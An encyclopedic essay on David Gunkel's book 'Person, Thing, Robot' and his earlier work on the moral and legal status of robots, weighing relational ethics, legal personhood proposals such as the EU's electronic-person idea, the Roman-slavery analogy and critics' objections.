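# David Gunkel's Person, Thing, Robot (2023) and the moral and legal status of machines

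## From The Machine Question to Person, Thing, Robot

*Person, Thing, Robot* (MIT Press, 2023) is a book about the moral and legal standing of robots and artificial intelligence by David J. Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University. Gunkel's name appeared in 73, more than a quarter, of the 256 publications by other authors on the moral consideration of artificial entities that Harris (2022) searched in *The History of AI Rights Research*.

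Western ethics and law divide everything into persons and things. Gunkel argues that robots fit neither category, and that we should abandon the division instead of trying harder to place robots within it. Gunkel developed this position over three books, and much of it is easier to understand in light of the first two, *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018).

### Persons, things and moral status

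A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, whereas kicking a parked car is wrong, if it is wrong at all, because of what it does to the owner. Philosophers also distinguish moral agents, which can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible, from moral patients, which others can wrong. A healthy adult is both, but a newborn is only a patient.

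Gunkel attacks an ontology, or account of what kinds of beings there are, that recognizes only persons and things. Persons hold rights, and things are what persons may own and use. According to Shimizu (2025), in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a robot a person, a thing, or something else?"), a review essay on the book, Gunkel traces the legal form of this division to Gaius (p. 23), a second-century Roman jurist who named persons and things among the matters law deals with. Immanuel Kant gave the division a moral form (p. 1), in which we may use a thing as a mere means to our ends but must respect a person. In both versions, anything that is not a person is a thing.

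"Person" in this sense is not limited to human beings. In a 2018 interview with the NIU Newsroom, the university's news service, Gunkel pointed out that IBM and Microsoft are already legal persons, with rights such as free speech. The concept of a person therefore does not by itself exclude machines. Things are property, which their owners may use, misuse and even abuse, so it matters a great deal whether a robot is classed as a person or a thing.

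### The Machine Question (2012)

Philosophers had argued for decades about the moral status of animals. Penguin Random House describes *The Machine Question* as a counterpart to that debate that considers whether intelligent machines can have moral responsibilities and whether they have any claim to moral consideration. Gunkel devotes one chapter to machines as moral agents and another to machines as moral patients, then challenges the questions themselves in a third.

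In the chapter on agency, Gunkel largely criticizes other people's work. Researchers in machine ethics wanted to know how a machine could make ethically acceptable decisions, and most of them left aside whether anyone could wrong the machine. Gunkel thinks it unrealistic to suppose that something could be a moral agent without also being a moral patient. He accuses the philosopher Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach of an "investigative bait and switch" (p. 105) for raising the question of machines' moral status and then backing away from it. Much of what follows comes from Allen's review of *The Machine Question* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

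In the chapter on patiency, Gunkel looks for a moral theory broad enough to include machines. Animal ethicists extended moral concern beyond human beings, but on Gunkel's reading they still dismissed whatever they excluded as "mere mechanisms" (p. 156). Environmental ethicists extended it further but still excluded machines. Luciano Floridi's information ethics includes them, but Gunkel rejects it as a totalising programme.

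Gunkel traces the exclusion of machines from moral consideration to René Descartes, who put the human soul on one side of a divide and bodies, animals and machines on the other. Philosophers after Descartes could exclude an animal by calling it a machine. Gunkel therefore calls the concept "the very mechanism of the exclusion of the other" (p. 128), a phrase quoted in Coeckelbergh's *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013). If he is right, nobody can simply add machines to the list of beings that count, because "machine" is the name for whatever the list leaves out. Gunkel ends without an answer, concluding that the machine opens "a kind of fundamental and irresolvable questioning" (p. 211).

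Allen complained that Gunkel's "machine" is a philosophical will-o'-the-wisp that escapes every attempt to say what lies inside and outside moral consideration. Gunkel also does not discuss an existing debate about real machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed a control system meant to make battlefield robots less prone to war crimes than human soldiers, and Noel Sharkey had replied that such robots perceive too crudely to tell combatants from non-combatants.

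Allen also denies that a moral agent must be a moral patient, arguing that one can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation. The example is weaker than it looks, since such a surgeon may need an operation tomorrow, while the dispute concerns agents that nobody could ever wrong. But Allen has good reason to say that a machine incapable of suffering can still do ethically significant things, and that it needs suitable controls whatever we call it. *The Machine Question* doesn't help with those controls, and Gunkel admits that it offers no practical advice. Allen acknowledges that Gunkel connected robot ethics to a much broader ethical discussion than earlier writers on machine ethics had.

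### Coeckelbergh and the relational approach

If inspecting a machine does not settle its status, one can look instead at how we and the machine relate to each other. Others besides Gunkel took this approach. Harris dates the start of a social-relational ethics for artificial entities to the late 2000s, and cites a 2010 article by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh's book *Growing Moral Relations* appeared in 2012, the same year as *The Machine Question*, and he and Gunkel reviewed each other's work. Gunkel has used the phrase "relational turn", which comes from Coeckelbergh, ever since.

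Both oppose the properties approach, the view that a being's moral status depends on qualities it has, such as consciousness or sentience. Coeckelbergh sets it out as a deduction: this robot has property *p*; whatever has *p* has moral status *s*; so this robot has *s*. Each premise is open to doubt. Nobody can observe consciousness or suffering from outside, so we cannot be sure that the robot has *p*. There is also no "Book of Values" in which to look up whether *p* confers moral status.

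People also treat robots in ways that don't match what they believe about them. Owners of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly people who live with Paro, a robot baby seal, usually know that it is a machine, yet they stroke it, talk to it and take care that it doesn't fall. A defender of the properties approach can only call this behavior a mistake.

The sceptical part of this argument is perhaps too strong, because it would count equally against our knowledge of other people. Coeckelbergh sees this difficulty and, prompted by a remark of Steve Torrance's, concedes that the demand for certainty is itself Cartesian. He bases his positive case on the knowledge people already have of the beings they live with. On the relational approach, moral status arises in how we relate and respond to a being. What matters morally is how it appears to us, and no way of appearing, such as "machine" or "companion",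 is correct in advance.

The disagreement between Gunkel and Coeckelbergh concerns Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher for whom ethics comes before ontology. In his review *Mark Coeckelbergh: Growing Moral Relations*, Gunkel (2013) calls the book "a real game changer" and criticizes it only for leaving out Levinas. But he adds that Levinas confined ethics to human beings and that Coeckelbergh's work could correct this.

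Coeckelbergh accepts the comparison but departs from Levinas on two points. First, he holds that relations with animals and robots must also be open to moral interpretation, and Gunkel agrees. Second, and more importantly, he looks beyond the encounter between an "I" and a "you". How a robot appears to someone also depends on language, social arrangements, technology and even religion, all of which are in place before the encounter begins. For example, nursing home staff who encourage a resident's attachment to Paro make possible a relation that disapproving staff would stifle.

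He also worries that Gunkel's version may spend so long discussing the "face" of the robot that it neglects what people learn through their bodies when they deal with one. Donna Haraway had made a similar complaint about Jacques Derrida, who wrote at length about being naked in front of his cat but said little about how the two greeted each other in the morning.

Gunkel told the NIU Newsroom that the status of another being depends on how it stands before us and "how we decide" to respond, so a decision is central to his account. For Coeckelbergh, moral status grows largely outside anyone's control and changes only as a whole form of life changes. He is also more doubtful than Gunkel about the machines themselves. He doubts whether relations with robots can ever become ethical relations in Levinas's full sense, though he sees room for moral experiences somewhere between that and the "mere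 machine".

### Robot Rights (2018)

In *Robot Rights*, Gunkel reaches the same conclusion more systematically. He starts from David Hume's observation that what is the case does not by itself establish what ought to be. He then asks two separate questions, whether robots can have rights and whether they should. Ginszt (2019) points out in *The Status of Robots in Moral and Legal Systems* that Gunkel uses the four combinations of answers as chapter titles.

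The most familiar position is that robots cannot have rights and therefore should not. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, argues that however independently computer systems come to behave, they remain products of human decisions, and so they are tools for which people must answer. Gunkel objects that this treats every artefact alike, no matter how people live with it. He told the NIU Newsroom that soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots name them, award them medals and have risked their lives to protect them. Johnson could accept these stories and say that the soldiers are sentimental about a tool. The stories show that the category of tool no longer describes how people treat such robots, but they don't show that it is the wrong category, as Gunkel needs them to.

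Others hold that robots can have rights and therefore should. As Harris recounts, William Lycan argued in 1985 that artificial humans are possible in principle and would have the same moral rights as we do. Most claims of this type are conditional and concern future machines, which will have rights if they become conscious or able to suffer. Gunkel replies by repeating his case against the properties approach. Philosophers have not agreed on which property matters, and they have no test to distinguish a machine that has it from one that simulates it.

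Another view, which the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends in "Robots Should Be Slaves", is that robots could have rights but should not get them. She argues that people decide what they build, so they can avoid building machines to which they would have obligations. Gunkel sees this as a demand for abstinence, because designers would have to leave certain machines unbuilt and users would have to suppress their social responses to existing machines.

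The last of the four views is that robots cannot have rights but should have them anyway. Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, has proposed legal protection for social robots on roughly these lines. She argues that people grow attached to robots even though the robots feel nothing, and that someone who gets used to mistreating a lifelike machine may go on to mistreat living beings. Kant argued against cruelty to animals in the same way. Gunkel objects that feelings are an unreliable basis for rights, and that on this account robots matter only for the sake of human beings. Still, Darling's proposal is the closest of the four to his own view, because it starts from how people respond to robots and does not require knowing what goes on inside them.

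Gunkel adopts none of the four. In each, one first decides what a robot is or could become and then asks how to treat it, even if only to declare that the two questions are independent. Following Levinas, Gunkel reverses the order. He argues that we meet other beings and have to respond to them before we know what they are, so "should" comes before "can". In the interview with the NIU Newsroom, he offered this proposal as a counterweight to the usual way of thinking and expressly not as a "moral theory of everything".

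### What the 2023 book adds

In each of the two earlier books, Gunkel takes a pair of terms that everyone in the debate uses (agent and patient in 2012, can and should in 2018), shows that the debate gets stuck, and asks whether the terms are to blame. *Person, Thing, Robot* questions the distinction between persons and things, on which both pairs rest. Asking whether a machine is an agent or a patient, or whether it can or should have rights, amounts to asking whether it belongs among persons, and anyone who answers "no" has classed it as a thing. This distinction was a background assumption in Gunkel's earlier work, and the 2023 book makes it the main subject. The 2013 review of Coeckelbergh already describes moral status as a matter of telling persons from "mere things", and in the 2018 interview Gunkel said that robots were neither persons like us nor things that we feel free to abuse.

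The old terms do not match the new ones perfectly. A dog is a moral patient on most accounts, but the law in most places treats it as property. A company is a legal person, though hardly anyone thinks it can suffer. Whether a being can be a moral patient is therefore a slightly different question from whether it is a person. Gunkel could answer that these cases support his argument, because they show that the categories of person and thing work badly even for beings that have nothing to do with robotics.

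*Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) has seven chapters, listed on Penguin Random House's page for the book. After the introduction, Gunkel asks whether robots are things (chapter 2) and what it means to be a person (chapter 3). Chapter 4 covers natural persons, such as individual human beings, and chapter 5 covers legal persons, meaning any entity the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties. Chapter 6, "Both/And", discusses proposals to treat robots as partly persons and partly things, with slavery as the historical model. Throughout, Gunkel contrasts "Critics", who reject moral or legal standing for robots, with "Advocates", who support it. He sides with neither, a point Smith (2023) emphasises in a review of the book. Gunkel makes his own proposal in chapter 7, "Deconstructing Things", which fills 24 of the 184 pages before the notes. Deconstruction is Derrida's way of unsettling a ranked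 pair of concepts without siding with either term.

The subtitle, "A Moral and Legal Ontology", is a little awkward because in 2013 Gunkel praised Coeckelbergh for refusing to present the relational approach as a new moral ontology. Readers who expect from it a finished replacement for the categories of person and thing will be disappointed. Shimizu reports that Gunkel warns them in the preface (p. xi) that the book is the starting point of a journey and not its destination.

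## Why Gunkel says a robot is neither a thing nor a natural person

Robots count as things in both common sense and law. In the Sentience Institute podcast interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Gunkel counted this view among the strongest arguments against giving robots rights. He also uses "robot" broadly, to include voice assistants and chatbots as well as machines with arms or wheels, because he holds that even software in the cloud has a body of servers and cables.

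### The case that robots are things

People make robots, own them and use them as tools. In Shimizu's summary of chapter 2, the Critics therefore hold that a robot remains an artefact however advanced it becomes, and cannot hold rights or duties (p. 30). Gunkel connects the point about tools with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that we ordinarily encounter things by using them, and so don't ask what they are. A carpenter driving in a nail, for example, has no reason to wonder what a hammer is (p. 24). In an earlier paper, Gunkel called the view of machines as tools the "default setting".

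The fact that people make, own and use robots supports the Critics' conclusion less well than it seems to. Ownership can't be the reason for calling something a thing, because the law lets us own only what it has already classed as a thing. Use doesn't settle the matter either, since hospitals use nurses, who are persons. Design is a stronger reason, but if engineers somehow built a machine that felt pain, few of us would think its origin made the pain unimportant. Most people are probably persuaded by the further assumption that there is nobody inside the robot to wrong. The Critics therefore have to defend a claim about a property the robot lacks.

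The Advocates begin with how people treat machines. Some writers use the term "quasi-others" for social robots such as Sony's robot dog AIBO and the talking tabletop robot Jibo, which they place somewhere between things and persons (p. 29). Children thank Alexa, though hardly anyone thanks a car. Gunkel told the Sentience Institute that in studies of robot abuse, people find it disturbing to harm a machine even after being told that it is just like a toaster. He considers this tendency to treat machines like people a normal part of human social life, and thinks we should manage it rather than try to forbid it.

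His interviewer, Michael Dello-Iacovo, objected that children also treat stuffed toys as if they could feel. Gunkel replied that we similarly feel for film characters we know are not real. The comparison helps the Critics more than it helps him, because nobody concludes that a character who makes viewers weep has a claim on them. Many Advocates rely on more than present behavior and expect robots to hold rights in the near future (p. 34). They must therefore explain what will have changed in the robots by then, and their answer usually concerns the qualities that make someone a person.

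### Natural persons and the hard cases

"Person" comes from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and it long meant a social role more than an inner nature (pp. 50–51). The inward meaning is more recent. John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being with reason and a reflective awareness of itself, and later philosophers such as Daniel Dennett worked in the same tradition (p. 52). Today, people ordinarily understand a natural person to be a living being that was born, is conscious of itself, and can feel.

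Robots fail the first condition of this definition. Bryson, one of the Critics Gunkel discusses, holds that a deliberately designed machine is not a person in any sense (p. 72). Gunkel answers that the definition is less stable than it looks (pp. 76–78). Infants, people in a coma, people with severe cognitive disabilities and brain-dead patients satisfy only part of it. Cyborgs, whose bodies are partly machine, and chimeras, which combine cells from different species, blur the line between what is born and what is made. Many cultures also draw the line elsewhere or less firmly, and Gunkel mentions the Japanese idea of *inochi*, or life.

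A cyborg is usually a human being to whom surgeons have added parts, so it tells us little about a machine that was never human. Chimeras show that the boundary is vague, but there can still be clear cases on both sides of it, just as we can tell a horse from a donkey even though mules exist. The infant and the coma patient are stronger cases against Locke's definition. Hardly anyone would deny that a newborn is a person, although it has neither reason nor reflective self-awareness. If it is a person, something other than those qualities must make it one. A critic can say that it belongs to the human species, or that it will develop the missing qualities. Gunkel can say that what matters is how the people around the child already relate to it. Both explanations fit the case, so it counts against Locke's definition but does not yet support the case for robots.

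The Advocates prefer to leave biology out. Gunkel cites the Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito for the idea that being a natural person depends on having certain features and abilities, not on what kind of being one is (p. 79). On some definitions of reason or self-awareness, an AI system might then qualify. As Smith describes the remaining disagreement, the Critics assume that machines will never have the qualities that make a person, while the Advocates assume that they eventually will.

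### The argument both sides use

Gunkel therefore finds the same pattern of reasoning behind both positions (p. 88). As one reviewer summarizes it, an entity must have quality Q to be a person, entity E gives evidence of having Q, and so E is a person or can count as one.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because a being could have a quality that is necessary for being a person and still lack something else that persons need. Being alive may be necessary for being a natural person, for example, but a mushroom is alive and is not a natural person. The mistake may lie only in the summary. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) state the first premise of the properties approach as "Property P is sufficient for moral status S", and with "sufficient" in place of "necessary" the conclusion follows. The second premise needs a smaller repair, because evidence of having Q is not the same as having it.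 Either E must actually have Q, or the conclusion must be only that E is probably a person.

The repair matters because the two sides need different premises. To show that a robot is a person, an Advocate needs a quality that is sufficient for personhood, whereas a Critic who denies it needs only a necessary quality that the robot lacks. Both sides believe that personhood depends on some quality, which is enough for Gunkel's purposes, but his objections do not affect them equally.

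### Determination, detection and decision

Gunkel raises three problems for anyone who sorts beings in this way, first for things (pp. 40–47) and again for persons. A companion robot, for example, might whimper when its owner drops it and afterwards back away from that owner. Someone might then propose that the robot is sentient, meaning it can feel pleasure and pain, and that we should therefore recognise it as a person.

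Determination is the problem of saying which quality makes something a person. If sentience is enough, dogs are persons too. If Locke was right that a person must be able to reflect on itself, a robot without that ability might feel every fall and still not be a person. Turner's *Will We Know Them When We Meet Them?*, an article on cyborgs and AI robots, concludes that some of both could in theory be persons, depending on how one defines the word. According to 王 (2026), in *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should we issue AI with an identity card?"), Gunkel also holds that people raise the standard as machines improve.

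Even if everyone agrees on sentience, there is still the problem of detection, which is finding out whether the robot has it. The whimper might express pain, or it might be a recording that a sensor sets off. Opening up the robot would show whether it was a recording, but inspecting a more complex system may not show whether it feels anything. Gunkel's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine relied on what LaMDA wrote in conversation, and Gunkel thinks this takes us back to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's.

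The third problem is who decides, and with what power, since no test is conclusive. The manufacturer might deny that the robot feels anything to keep selling it, or might advertise its feelings to charge more. The owner, a court and a parliament would each have their own interests, and the robot would have no say. Gunkel takes from the environmental ethicist Thomas Birch the point that only those already inside the moral circle can widen it. He told the Sentience Institute that Mary Wollstonecraft had to address her case for the rights of women to the men who held power.

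Defenders of the properties approach have a good reply to the problem of detection, which is that the robot's pain could still matter even if we can't tell whether it feels any. Doctors sometimes can't tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, and they are careful with such patients because consciousness matters. The uncertainty is a reason to look for better tests and take precautions in the meantime, but not to look for a different basis for moral status.

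A Critic can reply to the other two problems in a similar way. Philosophers disagree about which quality gives something moral status, but a Critic does not always need them to agree. If a simple companion robot lacks sentience, reason and self-awareness, it fails to qualify under any common proposal. As for the problem of decision, some decisions about who counts can be better than others, even though powerful people make them.

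Gunkel can answer that we have to treat the robot in some way now, before better tests are available. 王 reports that in a 2017 article Gunkel accused those who wait for proof of consciousness of deciding not to decide. That criticism is fair to people who use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't apply to someone who takes precautions in proportion to the chance that the robot feels.

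Gunkel also relies on detection himself. He said in the interview that "our current technologies don't have interests", although he thought that future ones might, and that we can guess a dog's interests fairly well. These are sensible judgments about what goes on inside other beings, and he could not make them if detection were hopeless. The difficulty of detection is therefore a matter of degree, and it is much more serious for borderline machines than for a toaster.

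### Past exclusions and the present deadlock

Gunkel responds to these problems by proposing to abandon the distinction between persons and things, rather than by working harder on the theory of consciousness. He gives three reasons in the introduction (pp. 13–16).

Gunkel first argues that the distinction between persons and things deserves suspicion because it has gone wrong so often, always at the expense of those without power. Lawyers and philosophers who used it refused to count women, slaves and animals as persons, and later generations judged many of these exclusions unjust (p. 13).

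Yet the history can also support the properties approach. The most natural explanation of why it was wrong to exclude women is that they could always reason and suffer, and men denied it or did not care. Jeremy Bentham argued for animals this way when he asked whether they could suffer, and Gunkel himself says that sentience has been a good benchmark for animal rights. On this reading, the reformers kept the category of person and corrected mistakes about which qualities mattered or who had them. But Gunkel can fairly insist that the test was never neutral in practice, because those who applied it also decided what counted as passing.

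His second reason is that the debate about robots is deadlocked, with plausible arguments on both sides. He compares it to the dispute between rationalists, who traced knowledge to reason, and empiricists, who traced it to experience (p. 15). Kant argued that both sides had assumed that our knowledge must conform to objects, and proposed instead that objects, as we experience them, conform to our ways of knowing. Gunkel thinks the Critics and Advocates also share a mistaken assumption, that whatever exists must be either a person or a thing.

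This is the weakest step in the argument, because debates get stuck for many reasons besides faulty categories. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, and evidence from the sea floor settled the question without anyone having to give up the concept of a continent. The dispute about robots could be similar, since Smith describes the two sides as disagreeing largely about what machines will one day be like. The dispute is also young. Gunkel began working on it in 2006 and recalls that at first he could easily keep track of who was arguing what.

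To show that the categories are at fault, Gunkel would have to show that the disagreement goes away without them, and it doesn't seem to. If we stopped using the words "person" and "thing" and asked only whether dropping the companion robot harms it, the Critics would still say no and many Advocates would say that it might. The deadlock justifies only trying another way of framing the question to see whether it helps. Gunkel's proposal would have to be justified, as Kant's was, by what it explains.

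The claim of a deadlock also depends on the book presenting both sides fairly. Smith thinks it does, describing the trilogy as "a type of neutral space" and finding no political agenda in it. Gogoshin, Mäkelä and Hakli (2023), in *Review Essay*, also praise the book, and Penguin Random House quotes their prediction that it will be "a staple among robophilosophers", but their praise is for its range and readability, not its balance. Another reviewer found the Critics' arguments weak beside the Advocates' and doubted that the Critics' own writings were to blame. If that impression is right, the book does not really describe a deadlock, because one side is ahead.

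In his interview with the Sentience Institute, Gunkel was asked for the best arguments for giving robots rights. He listed sentience, Darling's argument about the effects on human character, and his own relational approach. This is some evidence that he is closer to the Advocates than Smith's description suggests, though it does not make his account of the Critics inaccurate.

The same sceptical reviewer noticed that a book against binary thinking depends on its own binary of Critics and Advocates. Gunkel could reply that he found the two camps in the literature. Still, the labels obscure the common position that every robot now on sale is a thing but a future robot might be a person. Someone who holds this position is a Critic of current robots and an Advocate for future ones. They are not stuck between the two sides and have no obvious need for a new ontology.

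### A Western distinction

Gunkel's third reason is that the distinction between persons and things is Western, not universal. His introduction cites the Lakota, an Indigenous people of North America, as having a different ontology (p. 16), and chapter 7 gives further examples. The Cree, another Indigenous North American people, also divide beings into two classes, but neither class ranks above the other and the line between them shifts with circumstances (p. 168). Everything has its place within *wahkohtowin*, or kinship. In Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies, nobody is born a person, and one becomes a person through relations with others (pp. 168–169). Gunkel contrasts Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with the Ubuntu saying "I am because we are".

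The Roman and Christian origins of the distinction between persons and things don't show that it is wrong, so Gunkel needs a further argument. The Cree and Ubuntu examples show that people can live without a ranked and fixed division between the two. They give less support to the claim that we should drop the categories, because the Cree still have two classes and Ubuntu still has persons. It is also unclear what Ubuntu implies for robots, since that depends on whether a robot can take part in the life of a community in the way that makes someone a person.

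In the interview, Gunkel warned against Orientalism, by which he meant going to other cultures to extract whatever helps one's own project. He said that Westerners should approach other cultures as students, and stressed that there is no single Ubuntu or Indigenous philosophy. Shimizu, writing for Japanese readers, welcomes Gunkel's interest in *inochi* but cautions against the popular idea that the Japanese accept robots easily because their culture is animist, and asks for empirical evidence. Dello-Iacovo mentioned related research by the Sentience Institute, which found that people who believed more strongly that AIs and robots can have spirits also tended to give them more moral consideration. That finding is about individuals, so it doesn't show whether whole cultures differ in this way.

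## Legal personhood and the comparison with slavery

A robot that fails every test for being a natural person could still become a legal person, because lawmakers and judges create legal persons by recognising them. According to Shimizu, Gunkel follows the legal scholar Ngaire Naffine, who in 2009 described legal personhood as a formal and neutral device (p. 54). Legal personhood does not depend on the ability to think or feel. Companies have neither ability but can own property, sue and go bankrupt, while Roman slaves were not persons in law.

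The difficulty of detecting consciousness therefore matters much less here, since anyone can look up whether a legislature has made something a legal person. Lawmakers also don't have to give every legal person the same rights. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry. The practical question about robots is which rights and duties, if any, it would be useful to give them, and who would benefit.

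### Pedestrians, electronic persons and companies without people

Gunkel argues that robot rights are already an issue (p. 5). One of his examples, as Shimizu reports, is a 2020 Pennsylvania law that classes self-driving delivery robots as pedestrians (p. 4). This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because a robot with a pedestrian's right of way still cannot own anything, sign a contract or go to court, and the company operating the robot gains the use of the pavement.

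That gain can harm someone else. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship Technologies delivery robot had blocked the kerb ramp she needed and trapped her on the road. The University of Pittsburgh, in the same state, paused its trial of the robots. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue in *Robot Rights?* that debating the robot's right to the pavement in such a case is like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

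The best-known proposal for legal status came from the European Parliament. A working group of its Legal Affairs Committee delivered a draft on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the Parliament. The committee's report, by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, went to the full Parliament on 27 January 2017 (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017), and members passed a resolution on 16 February. The Parliament's record gives the vote as 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, but a Parliament press release gives 396, 123 and 85.

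In Shimizu's summary, the 2016 proposal would have recognised autonomous robots as electronic persons with specific rights and duties. The European Parliament (2017) adopted a more cautious text. Members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six options for dealing with the damage that robots cause. Five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. This option did not mention rights, and members added that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

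Even so, hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against legal personality for robots. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay opposing personhood for AI, they called this inappropriate under any legal model. The Commission could refuse the Parliament's recommendations as long as it gave its reasons.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that in some places software could gain legal powers without any new law (pp. 124–125). A limited liability company is already a legal person, and its founders can largely write its rules. Roughly, a founder could set up such a company, write an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control one, through which it could hold a bank account, sign contracts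 and sue. If Bayern is right, a law that only denies personhood to AI would leave this route open, and lawmakers who wanted to close it would have to change company law.

### A deadlock or a policy question?

Gunkel concludes that the legal debate gets stuck just as the debate about natural persons did. Both sides weigh the advantages and disadvantages of giving robots legal status, relying on forecasts of what would happen if lawmakers did so. He finds these forecasts as speculative as the claims about natural personhood, and thinks the case for classing robots as persons is about as strong as the case for classing them as things (p. 130).

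But some speculation is much easier to check. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, whereas if one country made insurance compulsory for delivery robots before another did, researchers could compare the two to see whether injured people were compensated sooner than under ordinary negligence law.

Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues that existing law can deal with gaps in accountability in the short term, although superintelligence might eventually force lawyers to rethink what law is. One existing tool is strict liability. As the European Parliament noted, it requires an injured person to prove only that the damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless, and the robot does not have to be a legal person.

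Evidence can't fully settle the legal question, because someone must first decide whose harms and benefits to count. If robots ever had interests of their own, a calculation that covered only humans would leave those interests out, and Gunkel could fairly say that the legal question depends on the moral one. This matters little for the robots now on sale if he is right that current technologies have no interests. The dispute over those robots looks like an ordinary policy question with some missing data.

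### The Roman slave as a model for robots

If a robot does not fit either category, perhaps it could belong to both. Roman law offers a precedent (p. 136). A slave was property, yet many slaves ran shops or farms for their owners. An owner could allow a slave a *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the owner still owned. Someone who traded with the slave and went unpaid could generally sue the owner, but only up to the value of the fund.

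The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version, for robots, of the peculium, the property a Roman master let a slave manage. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* takes up the idea as an alternative to electronic personhood, which seems premature at the present level of technology. Suppose a firm gives its purchasing software 10,000 euros to trade with. A supplier who can see the balance knows how much it is safe to sell on credit. If the software orders goods worth 15,000 euros and the firm refuses to pay, the supplier can recover 10,000 and loses the rest. The firm knows in advance the most it can lose, and the software doesn't need legal personhood.

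A digital peculium suits people who choose to deal with a robot better than people who don't. A supplier can turn away a robot with too little money behind it, but a pedestrian knocked down by a robot had no such choice. The European Parliament's options came close to a digital peculium, with funds for robots, limited liability for those who pay in, and a public register of the limits for property damage. Members also insisted that injured people should not recover less merely because the harm was not caused by a human. They did this without using the language of slavery, which suggests that the useful part of the Roman model can be kept without it.

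Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) argues that people should put human well-being first and that concern for robots distracts them from it. Bryson acknowledges that slavery involved treating people as less than human, and that the memory of this makes many of us reluctant to call anything inhuman. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed granting the rights of agency to whatever we can best understand as acting on intentions. Bryson calls this generous but disagrees. In a passage that Birhane and van Dijk quote, she suggests that dehumanization is wrong only "when it's applied to someone who really is human". On her view, since a robot is not human, calling it a slave wrongs nobody, and the word reminds owners that the machine is there to serve people.

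Gunkel calls such proposals "Slavery 2.0" and raises several objections to them. One is that Roman courts could punish a slave for a crime, but it is hard to say what punishing a robot would mean, and dividing the blame between the robot and its owner becomes very complicated (p. 145). This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy all of Roman slave law, but it hardly affects the peculium, which concerns debts. For injuries, a court can hold the owner or manufacturer liable, as it does when a badly maintained lorry hits someone.

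He also thinks that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its history (p. 146). As he told the Sentience Institute, even "robot" comes from a word for a worker or slave labourer. A society that filled its homes with machine slaves might bring back the relation of master and slave among human beings. Bryson's argument doesn't address this worry, which is about what happens to the owners, not whether anyone wrongs the machine.

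Gunkel's last objection is that the model would extend one culture's law to everyone else, imposing a mixture of person and thing on traditions that never divided the two (p. 150). He writes, in a passage that Smith quotes, that treating robots everywhere as slaves "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism" (p. 151). This is a good reason not to write Roman categories into an international treaty. It is a weaker objection to a single legislature making rules for its own territory, though even one country can contain several legal traditions, as Canada does.

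### Whom the comparison demeans

Birhane and van Dijk share Bryson's concern for human welfare but reject her title. They argue that a robot cannot be dehumanized because it was never human, so anyone who calls it a slave has first imagined it as a human being and then enslaved it. They compare a robot's owner with the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were hurting a stranger. The stranger was an actor and came to no harm, yet one participant searched the death notices in the newspaper for fear of having killed him. The robot is in the actor's position. Its owner does it no injustice but may still come to behave like a slave owner.

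Birhane and van Dijk object even more when writers on robot rights, including Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, list robots after the slaves and women whom people in power once excluded. They reply that we condemn slavery because owners used human beings as instruments, in other words as machines. They argue that adding robots to the list does nothing for the robots and "dehumanizes the actual humans in the list". They also dislike Coeckelbergh's remark that "we" emancipated slaves and women, because it makes emancipation sound like a favour from enlightened men.

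Shimizu notes that Gunkel takes up dehumanization as one of the main criticisms when he lectures on the book. Gunkel can reply that the list is about the people who drew the line, not a likeness between those they excluded. Birhane and van Dijk themselves credit him with never inventing future sentient machines to make his case. But the list persuades only if excluding robots might wrong them, as excluding women and slaves certainly did. The two sides dispute whether it would, so the history is a reason to ask the question but not evidence for either answer.

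### Companies, makers and responsibility

In a later paper, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale add the legal argument that robot rights would resemble corporate rights much more than human rights. In their view, corporate rights have mainly helped capital gain political and legal influence at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. A firm could program its product to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and regulators trying to restrict the product would then have to overcome its rights as well as the firm's objections. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale see a precedent in American gun law, where they think the Supreme Court has put gun owners' rights above public safety.

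They also deny that there is an independent machine to hold the rights. AI systems depend on human labour, including that of poorly paid workers who label training data, so calling a robot autonomous leaves these people out. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) has since brought a similar argument to a wider public. It argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability, and that technology investors now want to extend the idea to robots.

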